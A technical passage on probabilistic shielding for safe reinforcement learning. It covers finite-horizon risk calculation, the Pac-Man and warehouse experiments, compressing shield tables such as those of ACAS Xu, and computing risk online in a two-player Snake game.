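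Sound versions of value iteration avoid this error. Interval iteration, one of these, first assigns 0 to every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. It then computes a second sequence of values that descends from 1, and stops when the two sequences are close enough. The true risk lies between them, so a cautious designer can store the upper value. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a shield on sound value iteration because earlier methods with strict guarantees relied on linear programming, which scales poorly.

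For an unlimited horizon, the program can also save rounds by using each new value as soon as it computes it. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) reports that this method, the Gauss-Seidel variant, converges faster in practice. If the program updates the robot's states in the order B3, B2, B1, A, a single round gives all the final values. The method is wrong for a bounded horizon, because after one round the value at A includes a crash four steps away and is no longer V_1.

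### What a finite horizon means for the table

In many systems the unlimited-horizon calculation converges to a useless answer. Suppose a patrol robot never finishes its work, and at every step it can move carefully, with a crash probability of 0.001, or hastily, with a crash probability of 0.01. Even if it is always careful, its probability of crashing within k steps is 1 − 0.999^k, which tends to 1 as k grows. Every entry in the unlimited-horizon table is therefore 1, so the relative rule allows both actions and the absolute rule rejects both.

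With a horizon of ten steps, the careful action has a risk of about 0.0100 and the hasty one about 0.0189. The two values now differ in the table, but only by a factor of 1.9, although a single hasty step is ten times as dangerous as a careful one. Q_10 assumes careful behaviour for the other nine steps, and the risk of those steps counts towards both actions, which lowers the ratio. At 100 steps the ratio is below 1.1. Lengthening the horizon therefore weakens the relative rule in an environment with a steady background risk. For example, at δ = 0.5 the shield blocks the hasty action with a one-step horizon but allows it with a ten-step one.

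The k-step window moves with the agent, so the shield looks up a new k-step risk after each step. With a ten-step table, this risk excludes both the risk the agent has already run and any crash more than ten steps away. A separate calculation is needed to work out what the table implies for a whole run.

The horizon should extend at least from the last useful choice to the harm it can cause. In one test environment from Brorholt and colleagues (2026), an agent chooses between two roads and stays on the chosen one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other is dangerous but gives more reward. For every horizon they tried from 6 to 75 steps, the agent learned to take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe, but the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In their aircraft task, where an episode lasts only 20 steps,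 raising the horizon from 25 to 200 made no difference.

### Pac-Man and the warehouse

Jansen and colleagues first published the founding experiments for probabilistic shields in 2018. In their version of Pac-Man, the player earns 10 points for each dot and loses 1 point per step. It earns 500 points for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it, and either event ends the episode.

They first learned how the ghosts behave by watching them in small mazes. For each ghost position, they grouped Pac-Man's positions into zones, such as near or far and north or south, and estimated the probability of each exit from how often the ghost took it. They assumed that Pac-Man's exact position within a zone doesn't affect the ghost's behaviour, which let them use the same behaviour model in any maze.

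The safety model records where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whose turn it is to move. It leaves out the dots, because eating a dot does not affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. Since each dot can be present or absent, leaving them out shrinks the model of one classic maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. Storm then calculated the risks over a ten-step horizon. The agent was a simple learning program whose only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close. The scores and win rates are for its 300 training episodes.

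| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time (s) | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

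The shield raised the score in every maze, but the win rate is a better measure of safety. In the largest maze, the average score rose by about 470 points, but Pac-Man still failed to clear the maze in almost every episode. The shield kept Pac-Man alive long enough to eat many more dots before a ghost caught it. Under the requirement "do not get caught during the game", the shielded agent would have failed about as often as the unshielded one.

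In the warehouse experiment, a forklift that collects packages and takes them to an exit replaced Pac-Man, and other forklifts replaced the ghosts. Some corridors are too narrow for two vehicles to pass, and all the vehicles crowd near the exit. Without a shield, the forklift delivered everything in 16% of episodes, with an average score of −186. When the shield covered the two crossings nearest the exit, the figures were 31% and −27.6. With eight crossings they were 71% and 420, and covering more had very little further effect.

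### How they made the calculation fit

Even without the dots, 10^12 states are too many for ordinary value iteration, because storing V for a single round would take eight terabytes at eight bytes per value. Jansen and colleagues reduced the work in several ways.

The program calculated the risks for each decision state separately. From any one position, Pac-Man and the ghosts can reach only a limited part of the model within ten steps, so Storm needs to build only that part. Each part had roughly a million states. The work can be split this way because the relative rule never removes the safest action, so V stays the same wherever else the shield applies. The parts overlap, so the program calculates many values repeatedly, but it needs little memory and can spread the work over several processors. On one processor, the largest maze took about five and a half hours, or 0.07 seconds per call.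 The calculation leaves out ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within the horizon, which means more than 20 squares away if everyone moves one square per round.

In the warehouse, only some of the decision states were shielded. This reduces the number of calls but requires knowing in advance where the danger is. It also makes the values of Q at the shielded crossings less reliable, because they are computed on the assumption that later choices are safe, and nothing enforces this at unshielded crossings.

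The largest saving came from treating the adversaries one at a time. In a maze with 300 squares, Pac-Man and four ghosts have 300^5, or about 2.4 · 10^12, joint positions. Four separate models, each with Pac-Man and one ghost, have 360,000 between them. For each action, Jansen and colleagues calculated the minimal risk from each ghost and combined the results by the inclusion-exclusion principle. For two ghosts with risks r₁ and r₂, the combined risk is

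r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

They justified this step by the independence of the events: whether one ghost catches Pac-Man does not depend on whether another does.

### Escaping from one ghost into another

The formula is correct if Pac-Man follows one fixed route and the ghosts move independently of each other. But r₁ is the risk when Pac-Man makes the best moves against ghost 1, and r₂ is the risk when it makes the best moves against ghost 2. Pac-Man cannot do both if those moves differ.

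Suppose Pac-Man can enter a side corridor or stay in the open. If it enters, it must next turn left or right. Ghost 1 catches it with probability 0.8 on the left and never on the right, and ghost 2 does the reverse. Turning right gives the lowest risk from ghost 1, r₁ = 0, and turning left gives the lowest risk from ghost 2, r₂ = 0. The combined risk calculated for entering the corridor is therefore zero, although Pac-Man faces a risk of 0.8 whichever way it turns. Staying in the open carries a risk of 0.1 from each ghost, or 0.19 in total. A relative shield with any δ above zero would block that move and force Pac-Man to enter the corridor.

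In this Pac-Man model, the combined figure can be too low but never too high. Pac-Man's own moves always succeed, and each ghost reacts only to Pac-Man's position. Let S₁ and S₂ be the highest probabilities of escaping each ghost alone over a given number of steps, and W the highest probability of escaping both. With no steps left, W = S₁ · S₂, because both sides are 1 if Pac-Man is free and 0 if it is caught. Now suppose that W is at most S₁ · S₂ over k − 1 steps. Once Pac-Man has chosen a move a, the ghosts move independently, so its chance of escaping both over k steps is at most S₁(a) · S₂(a), where S₁(a) and S₂(a) are the best chances against each ghost alone after that move. Hence

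W ≤ max_a [S₁(a) · S₂(a)] ≤ max_a S₁(a) · max_a S₂(a)

The right-hand side is S₁ · S₂ over k steps, so the true minimal risk 1 − W is at least the combined risk 1 − S₁ · S₂. The last inequality holds with equality when one move is best against both ghosts, as when both come from the same side, and is strict when they come from different sides.

If Pac-Man's own moves could fail, the formula could also overestimate the risk. For example, if Pac-Man stalls with probability 0.1 and both ghosts then catch it, the true risk is 0.1, but the formula gives 0.19.

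A designer can get an upper limit on the risk from the same small models by fixing one escape route and calculating each ghost's risk along it. In the corridor, turning left gives a risk of 0.8 from ghost 1 and 0 from ghost 2, so the combined risk is 0.8, which is correct. In other cases the result can be too high, either because a different route is safer or because a policy that reacts to the ghosts does better than any fixed route. An overestimate is the safer kind of error because it makes the shield more cautious.

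Jansen and colleagues attribute the win rates of 0.07 with three ghosts and 0.00 with four to the ten-step horizon. They write that with this horizon the shield cannot keep Pac-Man free of encirclement long enough to finish the game. This is plausible, since a trap can take more than ten steps to close. But the shields for these mazes also combined risks that were minimised separately for each ghost, and the best escapes from different ghosts conflict when Pac-Man is encircled. A longer horizon would not remove the resulting error. In the corridor example, the combined figure stays at zero however many steps the calculation covers.

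The experiment cannot separate these causes, and there are others. The mazes with more ghosts are also larger than the one-ghost maze, so Pac-Man must survive longer to win. Jansen and colleagues also let the shield lower δ whenever the agent stopped making progress, which allowed riskier moves. A direct test would hold the maze, the horizon and δ fixed and calculate the risk from all three ghosts jointly. If the win rate rose well above 0.07, the decomposition would be at least part of the cause.

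### What size is feasible now

For models that fit in memory, the calculation is fast. In 2026, Heck and colleagues used Storm to calculate the unlimited-horizon minimal risks for four benchmarks with 15 to about 87,000 states. Each took less than a second on one processor core. The warehouse models in Pranger and colleagues' 2021 tests had 5,184 to 186,624 states. Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive-shielding experiments used models with at most 2,000 states, but re-estimating the model and recomputing the shield were still the most computationally intensive operations.

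Continuous systems take longer because the program also has to work out the transitions between the cells of a grid. The number of cells alone is a poor guide to the time needed. *Uppaal Coshy* reports times from 2025 for shields that forbid any violation and therefore need no probabilities. A bouncing-ball model with 1.43 million cells took 218 seconds, while a voltage converter with 136,800 cells took 1,430 seconds, nearly 70 times as long per cell. The converter responds more randomly, so the tool ran 20 simulations from each sample point instead of one.

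Choosing better variables can save more time than using a faster computer. When the tool's developers described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, they needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds of calculation.

Researchers are also moving the arithmetic to graphics processors. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) translates a model directly into tensor operations, which these processors handle well, instead of storing it as a large transition matrix. The method applies to Markov chains, which have no actions. It could evaluate a fixed policy over k steps, but computing a shield also requires taking the minimum over actions in every round.

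Faster hardware only partly offsets the growth in the number of states. Adding one moving object with 300 possible positions to a model of 87,000 states increases it to 26 million states, which is still manageable. Adding a second such object increases it to 7.8 billion, and storing one value per state then takes about 63 gigabytes, not counting the transitions.

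## Storing, looking up and updating a precomputed shield

The calculation gives a risk for every action in every state, so the table's size is the number of states times the number of actions times the bytes per value. In the 27 × 25 Pac-Man maze of Jansen and colleagues, Pac-Man and one ghost can each stand on at most 675 squares, so they have at most 675² = 455,625 joint positions. With four actions and 4-byte values, each position takes 16 bytes and the whole table about 7.3 MB. Four such tables, one per ghost, take about 29 MB. A joint table for 10^12 states would take 16 TB.

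If the program numbers the squares from 0 to 674, it can look up the state with Pac-Man on square p and the ghost on square g by reading entry number 675p + g directly. The lookup takes the same time for a horizon of ten steps as for a horizon of a thousand.

### What to store for each state

The designer can save space by storing less about each state. These figures are for a shield that considers only the current state, and one that also considers the history needs more space.

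| Stored for each state | Bytes per state | One ghost | 10^12 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four action risks, 4 bytes each | 16 | 7.3 MB | 16 TB |
| Four action risks, 2 bytes each | 8 | 3.6 MB | 8 TB |
| Minimal risk only, 4 bytes | 4 | 1.8 MB | 4 TB |
| One allow-or-block bit per action | 0.5 | 0.23 MB | 0.5 TB |

The usual 2-byte format, half precision, keeps about three significant digits for values above roughly 0.00006. The designer should use it to store the risk rather than the probability of staying safe, because numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart in this format. A safety probability of 0.9998 would round to 1, so a risk of 0.0002 would be recorded as no risk.

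If the table holds only the minimal risks V_{k−1}, the shield can calculate each Q_k at run time by averaging over the next states. This also requires the transition probabilities and a small calculation at every decision.

Storing one bit per action saves the most space, but the operator then needs the full table of risks to change δ or λ. The shield also can no longer combine risks. Suppose a move carries a risk of 0.04 from each of two ghosts, and λ = 0.05. Each ghost's table marks the move as allowed, but the combined risk is 0.078, which is over the limit.

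The bits also don't record which action is safest when every action fails the threshold. Rieder and colleagues' shield marks the safest action as allowed in such states. This takes no extra space, but the entry then looks the same as one for a state where only one action passes. Two more bits per state could record the risk category, so that the system can warn an operator when it is in a dangerous state.

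We can also store only the states in which the shield blocks an action, and allow every action elsewhere. Each entry then needs a label to identify its state, which takes 5 bytes if there are 10^12 states. With four bits per state for the shield itself, each entry grows from 0.5 to 5.5 bytes, so this saves space only if the shield blocks an action in fewer than about 9% of states.

### Decision trees and decision diagrams

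Neighbouring states often have the same allowed actions, so a table of decisions is full of repetition. Decision trees and decision diagrams remove much of it.

Each node of a decision tree tests something about the state, such as whether the nearest car is less than 20 metres away, and the result determines which node comes next. The leaf at the end of the path lists the allowed actions. Rieder and colleagues used the program dtControl to build trees for their shields. They split the states until no leaf contained two states with different allowed actions, so the tree allows the same actions as the table in every state. They also built smaller trees that only sort states into the four risk categories. For a critical or dangerous state, a further tree shows which actions are allowed.

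| Shield | Table entries | Nodes in the full tree | Nodes in the category tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 |
| Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 |
| Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 |
| Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 |
| Taxiing aircraft, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 | 39 and 37 | 21 and 33 |

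Rieder and colleagues wanted trees that people can read, so they measured size in nodes rather than bytes. Each node has to store a test and the addresses of two other nodes. The table has 418 times as many entries as the 555-node tree has nodes, but if a node takes 16 bytes and an entry takes one, the table uses only about 26 times as much memory.

All the shields in the table above also have a risk limit of zero. The experiments with a limit above zero, set at 0.075, used a grid world with holes where the agent slips with probability 0.05. The trees stayed small even on large grids when about 4% of the squares were holes, but they grew when 20% were, because holes close together make it harder to separate critical states from dangerous ones.

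The size of a tree also depends on which tests it can use. Rieder and colleagues wrote some by hand, such as whether the car can still brake in time. They report that adding one more hand-written test for a few special cases would make the trees for the largest highway shield drastically smaller.

Each node of a binary decision diagram (BDD) tests one bit of the state's description. Every path tests the bits in the same order, and nodes with identical continuations are merged. Suppose a shield blocks "forward" if an obstacle is near and either the floor is wet or the robot is moving fast. A table needs eight entries, one for each combination of these three conditions. A diagram that tests "near" first needs only three nodes, because "forward" is always allowed when nothing is near. A diagram that tests "wet", then "near", then "fast" needs four, and the order affects size much more in large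 diagrams.

A BDD built from every entry of a table preserves every decision. A decision tree does so only if it grows until no leaf mixes different decisions. If the designer limits the tree's size, some leaves will cover states that the shield should treat differently. The cautious choice is for each leaf to allow only the actions that the table allows in all of the leaf's states. The tree may then block actions that the table allows, and some leaves may allow no action at all, but the tree never allows an action that the table blocks. Labelling each leaf with its most common decision produces fewer errors, but some of them allow unsafe actions.

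### ACAS X: a table on board an aircraft

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. Its developers calculated the advice in advance from an MDP. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, describes an encounter by seven variables: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advisory. For horizontal manoeuvres, it advises either no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

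ACAS Xu uses a table of scores that weigh collisions against disruptive alerts, and it issues the advisory with the best score. It is therefore not strictly a probabilistic shield, but its table raises the same storage problems as a table of risks.

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original calculation produced a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states in regions where the scores vary smoothly made the table 180 times smaller. The reduced table still had 120 million states with five scores each and took up over 2 GB. The certified computers on existing aircraft could not hold that much, and Julian and colleagues estimated that anything below 120 MB would fit.

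Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters took only 2.4 MB and was wrong in 2.02% of the 120 million states. In many states the two best scores are close together, so a small error in either can change the advisory. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a larger penalty for underestimating the best score or overestimating the others. It then preserved 90–94% of the turn advisories, compared with 72–74% with an ordinary penalty.

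In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 with the table. The network can do better than the table it was trained on because it varies smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest one. But it took 50 times as long to run, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, each covering one part of the table. At first these made near-collisions about 25% more likely than an updated version of the table did. After two changes to the training, the rates were almost the same, at 1.45 and 1.47 in 10,000, but the networks still reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

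One of those changes was needed because compression had made the system harder to adjust. Engineers tune ACAS Xu by adding costs to the stored scores at run time, for example to keep it from ending a strong turn too early. The training penalty had widened the gap between the best score and the rest, so the same added costs changed fewer of the network's advisories. Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks to account for these costs. A compressed table of risks could have the same problem if its designer tests it at only one threshold.

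### Checking the compressed system again

Unlike a table, which has a finite number of entries, a neural network accepts infinitely many inputs, so simulations can cover only some of them. Researchers therefore tried to prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks, such as that the system always commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. These proofs can be slow, and *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a faster check that uses compressed versions of 27 of the networks. The check returned "unsafe" for nine of these, which did not settle whether the original networks were safe.

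Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that even a network with all these properties could let two aircraft collide, because a collision depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft responds to them. They worked backwards from the collisions, one second at a time, to find every earlier situation from which the networks' advisories would lead to one. If this search reached a point where the aircraft were still outside the system's range, they had found a complete path to a collision.

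They found collisions even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They had rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to make the search finite, but they confirmed that the collisions also occur without rounding. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded system safe. These results apply to an early prototype of the networks, not to the tables.

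*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by compressing the tables exactly. It describes the tables as certified and used in operation. There are five, one for each previous advisory, and each has nearly 90 million states and takes 944 MB. Boniol and colleagues wrote each state as 30 bits and built a binary decision diagram for each advisory. They used a binary code in which neighbouring grid values differ by one bit, so that similar states share more of the diagram. For one table, reordering the bits reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

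The finished diagrams take 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table. Much of the saving comes from discarding the scores. A table with only the best advisory would need three bits per state, or about 34 MB, and the diagrams are 12 to 19 times smaller than that.

Boniol and colleagues checked that every state has exactly one advisory, then compared the program generated from the diagrams with every entry in the tables. The program averaged 0.45 microseconds per lookup on a desktop computer, and at that speed checking one table takes about 40 seconds. The original table averaged 123 microseconds per lookup, which is very slow for reading a few bytes from memory, so how the table was accessed may explain much of the difference.

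Exact compression also preserves any mistakes in the table. Boniol and colleagues tested ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for the networks. Four failed on at least one of the five tables, and the original tables contained the same violations. Either the tables contain bad advice for those states or the properties are the wrong ones to require.

Without the scores, the diagrams also cannot handle several intruders at once. ACAS Xu handles them by combining the scores for each intruder, much as Jansen and colleagues combined the risks from separate ghosts. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger.

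### Changing the requirement

A new set of bad states is harder to deal with than a new threshold, because it can change the risk in every state from which the agent might reach them.

If the designer removes some bad states from the requirement, the old risks can be too high but never too low. A shield with an absolute threshold therefore remains safe, although it may block too much. The relative rule, however, can allow actions that it should now block. Suppose the safest action has a risk of 0.02 and another has a risk of 0.04, so both pass at δ = 0.5. If the new risks are 0 and 0.02, the rule should block the second action, but a shield using the old table still allows it.

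Adding bad states is the more common problem, for example when a robot discovers obstacles as it moves. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, assemble a new shield from stored parts. Their requirements are absolute, so each shield allows only actions after which the robot can avoid the obstacle forever. Before deployment, they compute a separate shield for each possible obstacle. At run time, they combine the shields for the obstacles that are present in two steps:

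1. In each state, keep only the actions that all these shields allow.
2. Remove any state with no remaining action, then any action that could lead to a removed state, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because two shields can each rely on a different escape, as the separate calculations for two ghosts did in Pac-Man's side corridor. If the obstacles are on opposite sides of a fork and the robot cannot turn back, each shield lets the robot enter. At the fork, no action passes both shields, so the second step removes the fork and then blocks the entrance. The first step never discards an action that is safe from both obstacles, because such an action must be safe from each one separately.

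Corsi and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that sees only a small square around itself. The coarsest of three grids divides this square into 400 cells, any of which may contain an obstacle. Preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles would require 2^400 shields, but their method needs only 400. Preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one from scratch. However, the robot in the model makes a new control decision every 0.1 seconds, so most of these updates would come too late if it kept moving.

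A new requirement can also arrive too late to be met. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the robot's view as an obstacle. The robot therefore never moves into a position from which it could not avoid an obstacle just out of sight. Once it sees that an area is free, that area no longer counts as an obstacle. The robot never collided in their tests, but it sometimes got stuck.

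The method does not apply directly to probabilities, and Corsi and colleagues leave that extension to future work. The minimal risk of reaching either of two bad sets is at least the larger of the minimal risks for each set alone, but it can be far higher than both, as it was for the two ghosts. Fixing one escape policy in advance again gives an upper limit. If the table stores the risk of reaching each bad set under that policy, the probability of reaching either set is at most the sum of the two stored risks. An action with stored risks of 0.02 and 0.01 therefore has a combined risk of at most 0.03, which is within a threshold of λ = 0.05.

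*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also combines stored parts, but its requirements can include things that must keep happening, such as deliveries. Each requirement has a stored template with three kinds of entry: actions the agent must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep taking some action if it keeps getting the chance. When a new requirement arrives, the program merges that requirement's template with the existing one. If an action stops working, for example because a motor fails, the program marks it as forbidden and resolves any conflicts.

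At run time, the shield adjusts the agent's action probabilities. It sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero and raises the probability of actions in a required group each time the agent could take one but doesn't. Suppose an action in this group has a probability of 0.05, the only alternative has 0.95, and the shield adds 0.1 for each missed chance. After five missed chances, the values are 0.55 and 0.95, so the required action has a probability of about 0.37 after normalization.

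Computing the templates took about an hour for a 2.2-million-state model of a shared kitchen. The guarantee still holds after a change only if the agent is in a state from which it can meet all the requirements together. Anand and colleagues argue that this is often the case for robots that can retrace their steps. The templates guarantee that a requirement is met either always or with probability 1, but they do not limit the probability of harm to a chosen value such as 5%.

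### How stored shields fail

A lookup can fail because the table has no entry for the current state. The state may lie outside the modelled range, or the designer may have assumed that the system could never reach it. In a table that lists only blocked actions, a missing state looks like a safe one, so the shield allows every action and gives no warning. The program should check the range before each lookup, use the fallback action if the state is outside it, and record the event. Repeated events suggest that the model is too small. A permissive default needs a separate justification. The prototype that Bak and Tran analysed advises no action when the other aircraft is more than 60,760 feet away, which makes sense at that distance but would not for an aircraft flying faster than the table allows for.

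Rounding can move a risk across the threshold. If the table stores risks to two decimal places, a risk of 0.054 becomes 0.05, and the shield allows the action at λ = 0.05. Rounding every risk up avoids this. For the relative rule, the designer should round Q up and V down, but must then allow the safest action explicitly, because the rounded values could cause the rule to block it. If V is small enough to round to zero and the other risks are not, the relative rule blocks every action except the safest. A sudden increase in blocked actions in the safest parts of the model is a sign of this.

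The shield also rounds the state when it looks up the nearest grid point. Near the boundary between two cells, small measurement errors can make the shield alternate between allowing and blocking the same action. ACAS Xu reduces the effect of sensor errors by looking up several possible states and taking a weighted average of their scores. A shield could do the same with stored risks or, more cautiously, use the highest one. If it stores only bits, its only option is to block an action that is blocked in any of the possible states.

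A table can also be out of date because the environment or the requirement has changed since it was calculated. One sign is that the system makes transitions that are impossible under the model, or dangerous ones much more often than the model predicts. Compressed copies can also be out of date. When Boniol and colleagues compared five of the older ACAS Xu networks with the current tables, the networks agreed on only 57–70% of the states that call for a turn. Those networks were trained on an earlier and smaller table, so the figures do not show how much of the disagreement comes from compression. Storing a version number for the model, the requirement and the horizon with every table and compressed copy would let the system detect such a mismatch before it starts operating.

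## Computing bounded-horizon risk while the system runs

Könighofer and colleagues proposed online lookahead in 2020 for agents that share an environment with other agents, and extended it in 2022. While the agent carries out one decision, their shield builds and analyses a small model for the next decision.

### Building the local model

Könighofer and colleagues describe the environment as a map of locations joined by edges. Each agent moves along one edge per turn. It chooses a task only at certain locations, such as junctions, and each task is a sequence of moves that ends at another such location. The shield supervises one agent, for example a warehouse robot. For every other agent, such as a forklift, the designer supplies the probability of each task at each junction. A state of the MDP records where all the agents are, which moves of their current tasks remain and whose turn it is.

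The calculation for the next junction begins as soon as the robot leaves the last one.

1. The shield takes the state just after the robot's choice as the starting point of a new model.
2. It adds every state that could arise before the robot reaches the next junction. The robot has no choices in this period, so the model branches only where another agent picks a task.
3. From each state in which the robot could arrive at the junction, it adds all the robot's options and all the other agents' moves for another k turns.
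4. It works backwards from the last turn to find the minimal risk of each task the robot could choose at the junction.
5. It applies the relative or absolute threshold and blocks the tasks that fail.

The shield labels each state with the number of turns since the start. The model therefore has no loops, and a single backward pass computes every value. Routes that reach the same state after the same number of turns share one entry.

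The size of the local model depends on how far the agents can move in k turns, not on the size of the building. On an open grid, a vehicle can reach at most 2k² + 2k + 1 squares in k moves, which is 221 squares for k = 10. A robot and two forklifts then have up to 221³, or about 10.8 million, joint positions. For k = 20 they have up to about 595 million, 55 times as many. Corridors greatly reduce these numbers because they leave the agents few choices. Könighofer and colleagues expect the method to fail if every state is a decision state, because the local model becomes too large and the shield has almost no time to analyse it.

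### Recalculating when another agent moves

While the robot is on its way to the junction, the other agents' moves are still uncertain, so the shield calculates each task's risk as an average over all the situations in which the robot might arrive.

Suppose a forklift will turn left at the junction with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If the robot follows it into the same aisle, they collide with probability 0.5, and otherwise they do not collide. The robot's average risk is 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.4 if it turns left and 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1 if it turns right. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks the left turn because 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.2 is more than the 0.1 risk of turning right.

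If the forklift then turns right, the true risks are 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right. A shield that still used the averages would force the robot to follow the forklift. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recalculate the risks whenever another agent makes a choice, if there is enough time before the junction. They present this as an optimisation, but without it the shield in this example blocks the safe left turn.

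The update can be very quick because the backward pass has already computed a value for every state in the local model. The shield can move the starting point to the state it has just observed and reuse those values. A task whose risk was zero keeps that value, because an average of probabilities can be zero only if they are all zero.

### The Snake experiments

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the opponent does. The shield protected one snake from collisions with the other snake and with its own body. For each snake, it stored the positions of the head, the tail and the crossings under the body, which together determine where the rest of the body lies.

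The timing experiment ran 200 shield computations for each setting, with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29 steps. It used a computer with a 2.4 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
| 20 | Under 1 second | About 3 seconds |
| Close to 30 | More than 10 seconds | Minutes |

The time grew exponentially with the horizon. The longest time roughly tripled between horizons 17 and 20, a factor of about 1.44 per step. At the same growth rate, it would reach about 80 seconds at horizon 29, in line with the reported minutes. A computer ten times as fast would then extend the horizon by only about six steps in the same amount of time.

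The measured times rose only slightly with longer snakes. In the worst case, the number of states is proportional to h · l^(n₁ + n₂), where h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of crossings that the two snakes can reach. With three crossings each, this formula gives about 11 times as many states for length 15 as for length 10, so it greatly overestimates the effect of length. Each additional snake multiplies the worst case by l^n, where n is the number of crossings that snake can reach.

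In the first playing experiment, the shield looked 15 steps ahead and allowed only the safest corridors (δ = 1). Könighofer and colleagues trained one simple learning agent with the shield and one without it, then ran 100 games with each. The shielded agent won 96 games and the unshielded agent won 54. During training, the shielded agent lost no games through collisions.

This comparison changes both the training and the protection during play. The 2022 experiments with a neural-network agent separate these two factors. Each agent played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield that used an absolute threshold of λ = 0.01.

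| Training | Wins without shield in play | Wins with shield in play |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, λ = 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Shield that penalises blocked actions, λ = 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Shield that penalises blocked actions, λ = 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With a shield during play, each of the four agents won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games, regardless of how it was trained. The agents lost only when the opponent finished its apples first, never through a collision. But 1,000 games without a collision are compatible with a collision probability of up to 0.3% per game, at 95% confidence. The shield gave the agent trained without one a modest gain of 43 wins per 1,000 games. This agent had already learned to avoid most collisions, whereas the simple agent in the first experiment knew only the distance to the next apple.

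### Why six hours and one second are not comparable

Könighofer and colleagues compare their timings with the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed to precompute a Pac-Man shield with a horizon of ten. They acknowledge that the precomputation covered only one ghost, and that the Pac-Man program combined the results for four ghosts during play. Precomputing all four jointly would have taken far longer, so in this respect the comparison favors precomputation.

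In another respect, the comparison is unfair to precomputation, because the six hours covered about 270,000 model-checking calls, while a second of lookahead covers one decision. If every decision takes a second, the online shield uses six hours of computing in 21,600 decisions, and it must keep computing for as long as the system runs. The two experiments also used different games and maps. A fair test would run both designs on the same model with the same horizon and report time per decision, total time and number of distinct states visited.

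Könighofer and colleagues also estimate that precomputing a shield for their Snake map would take days at horizons close to 30, because each of thousands of decision states would need more than ten seconds. This estimate assumes a separate calculation for every state. Value iteration over the whole model would share much of the computation between states, if the model fitted in memory. Lookahead has a clearer advantage when the system visits only a small fraction of the possible states, or when the map changes before a precomputed table has saved as much computation as it took to build.

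### Methods and timings from 2026

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a backup policy alongside the agent's ordinary one. Before each action, its shield calculates the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. The backup policy fixes all the later choices, so the shield does not have to search for the safest ones. Over the same horizon, this probability is never lower than Q_k, which assumes the safest possible later choices.

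The method's exact mode needs the true transition probabilities and guarantees the required level of safety from the start of training. Another mode checks actions over a finite horizon while the system runs. Its guarantee is only statistical because it estimates the probabilities from observed data.

The calculation takes longer when the agent cannot observe its state exactly and the shield must track the states the agent might be in. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) compares several shields for such agents on a server processor. On TaxiNet, a benchmark based on a taxiing aircraft, the simplest shield averaged 9.4 microseconds per call. One that uses sampling averaged 21.2 milliseconds, and the most thorough, which solves linear programs at each step, averaged 83.1 milliseconds. On a larger benchmark called Refuel, the sampling shield took 383.9 milliseconds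 and the linear programs were infeasible.

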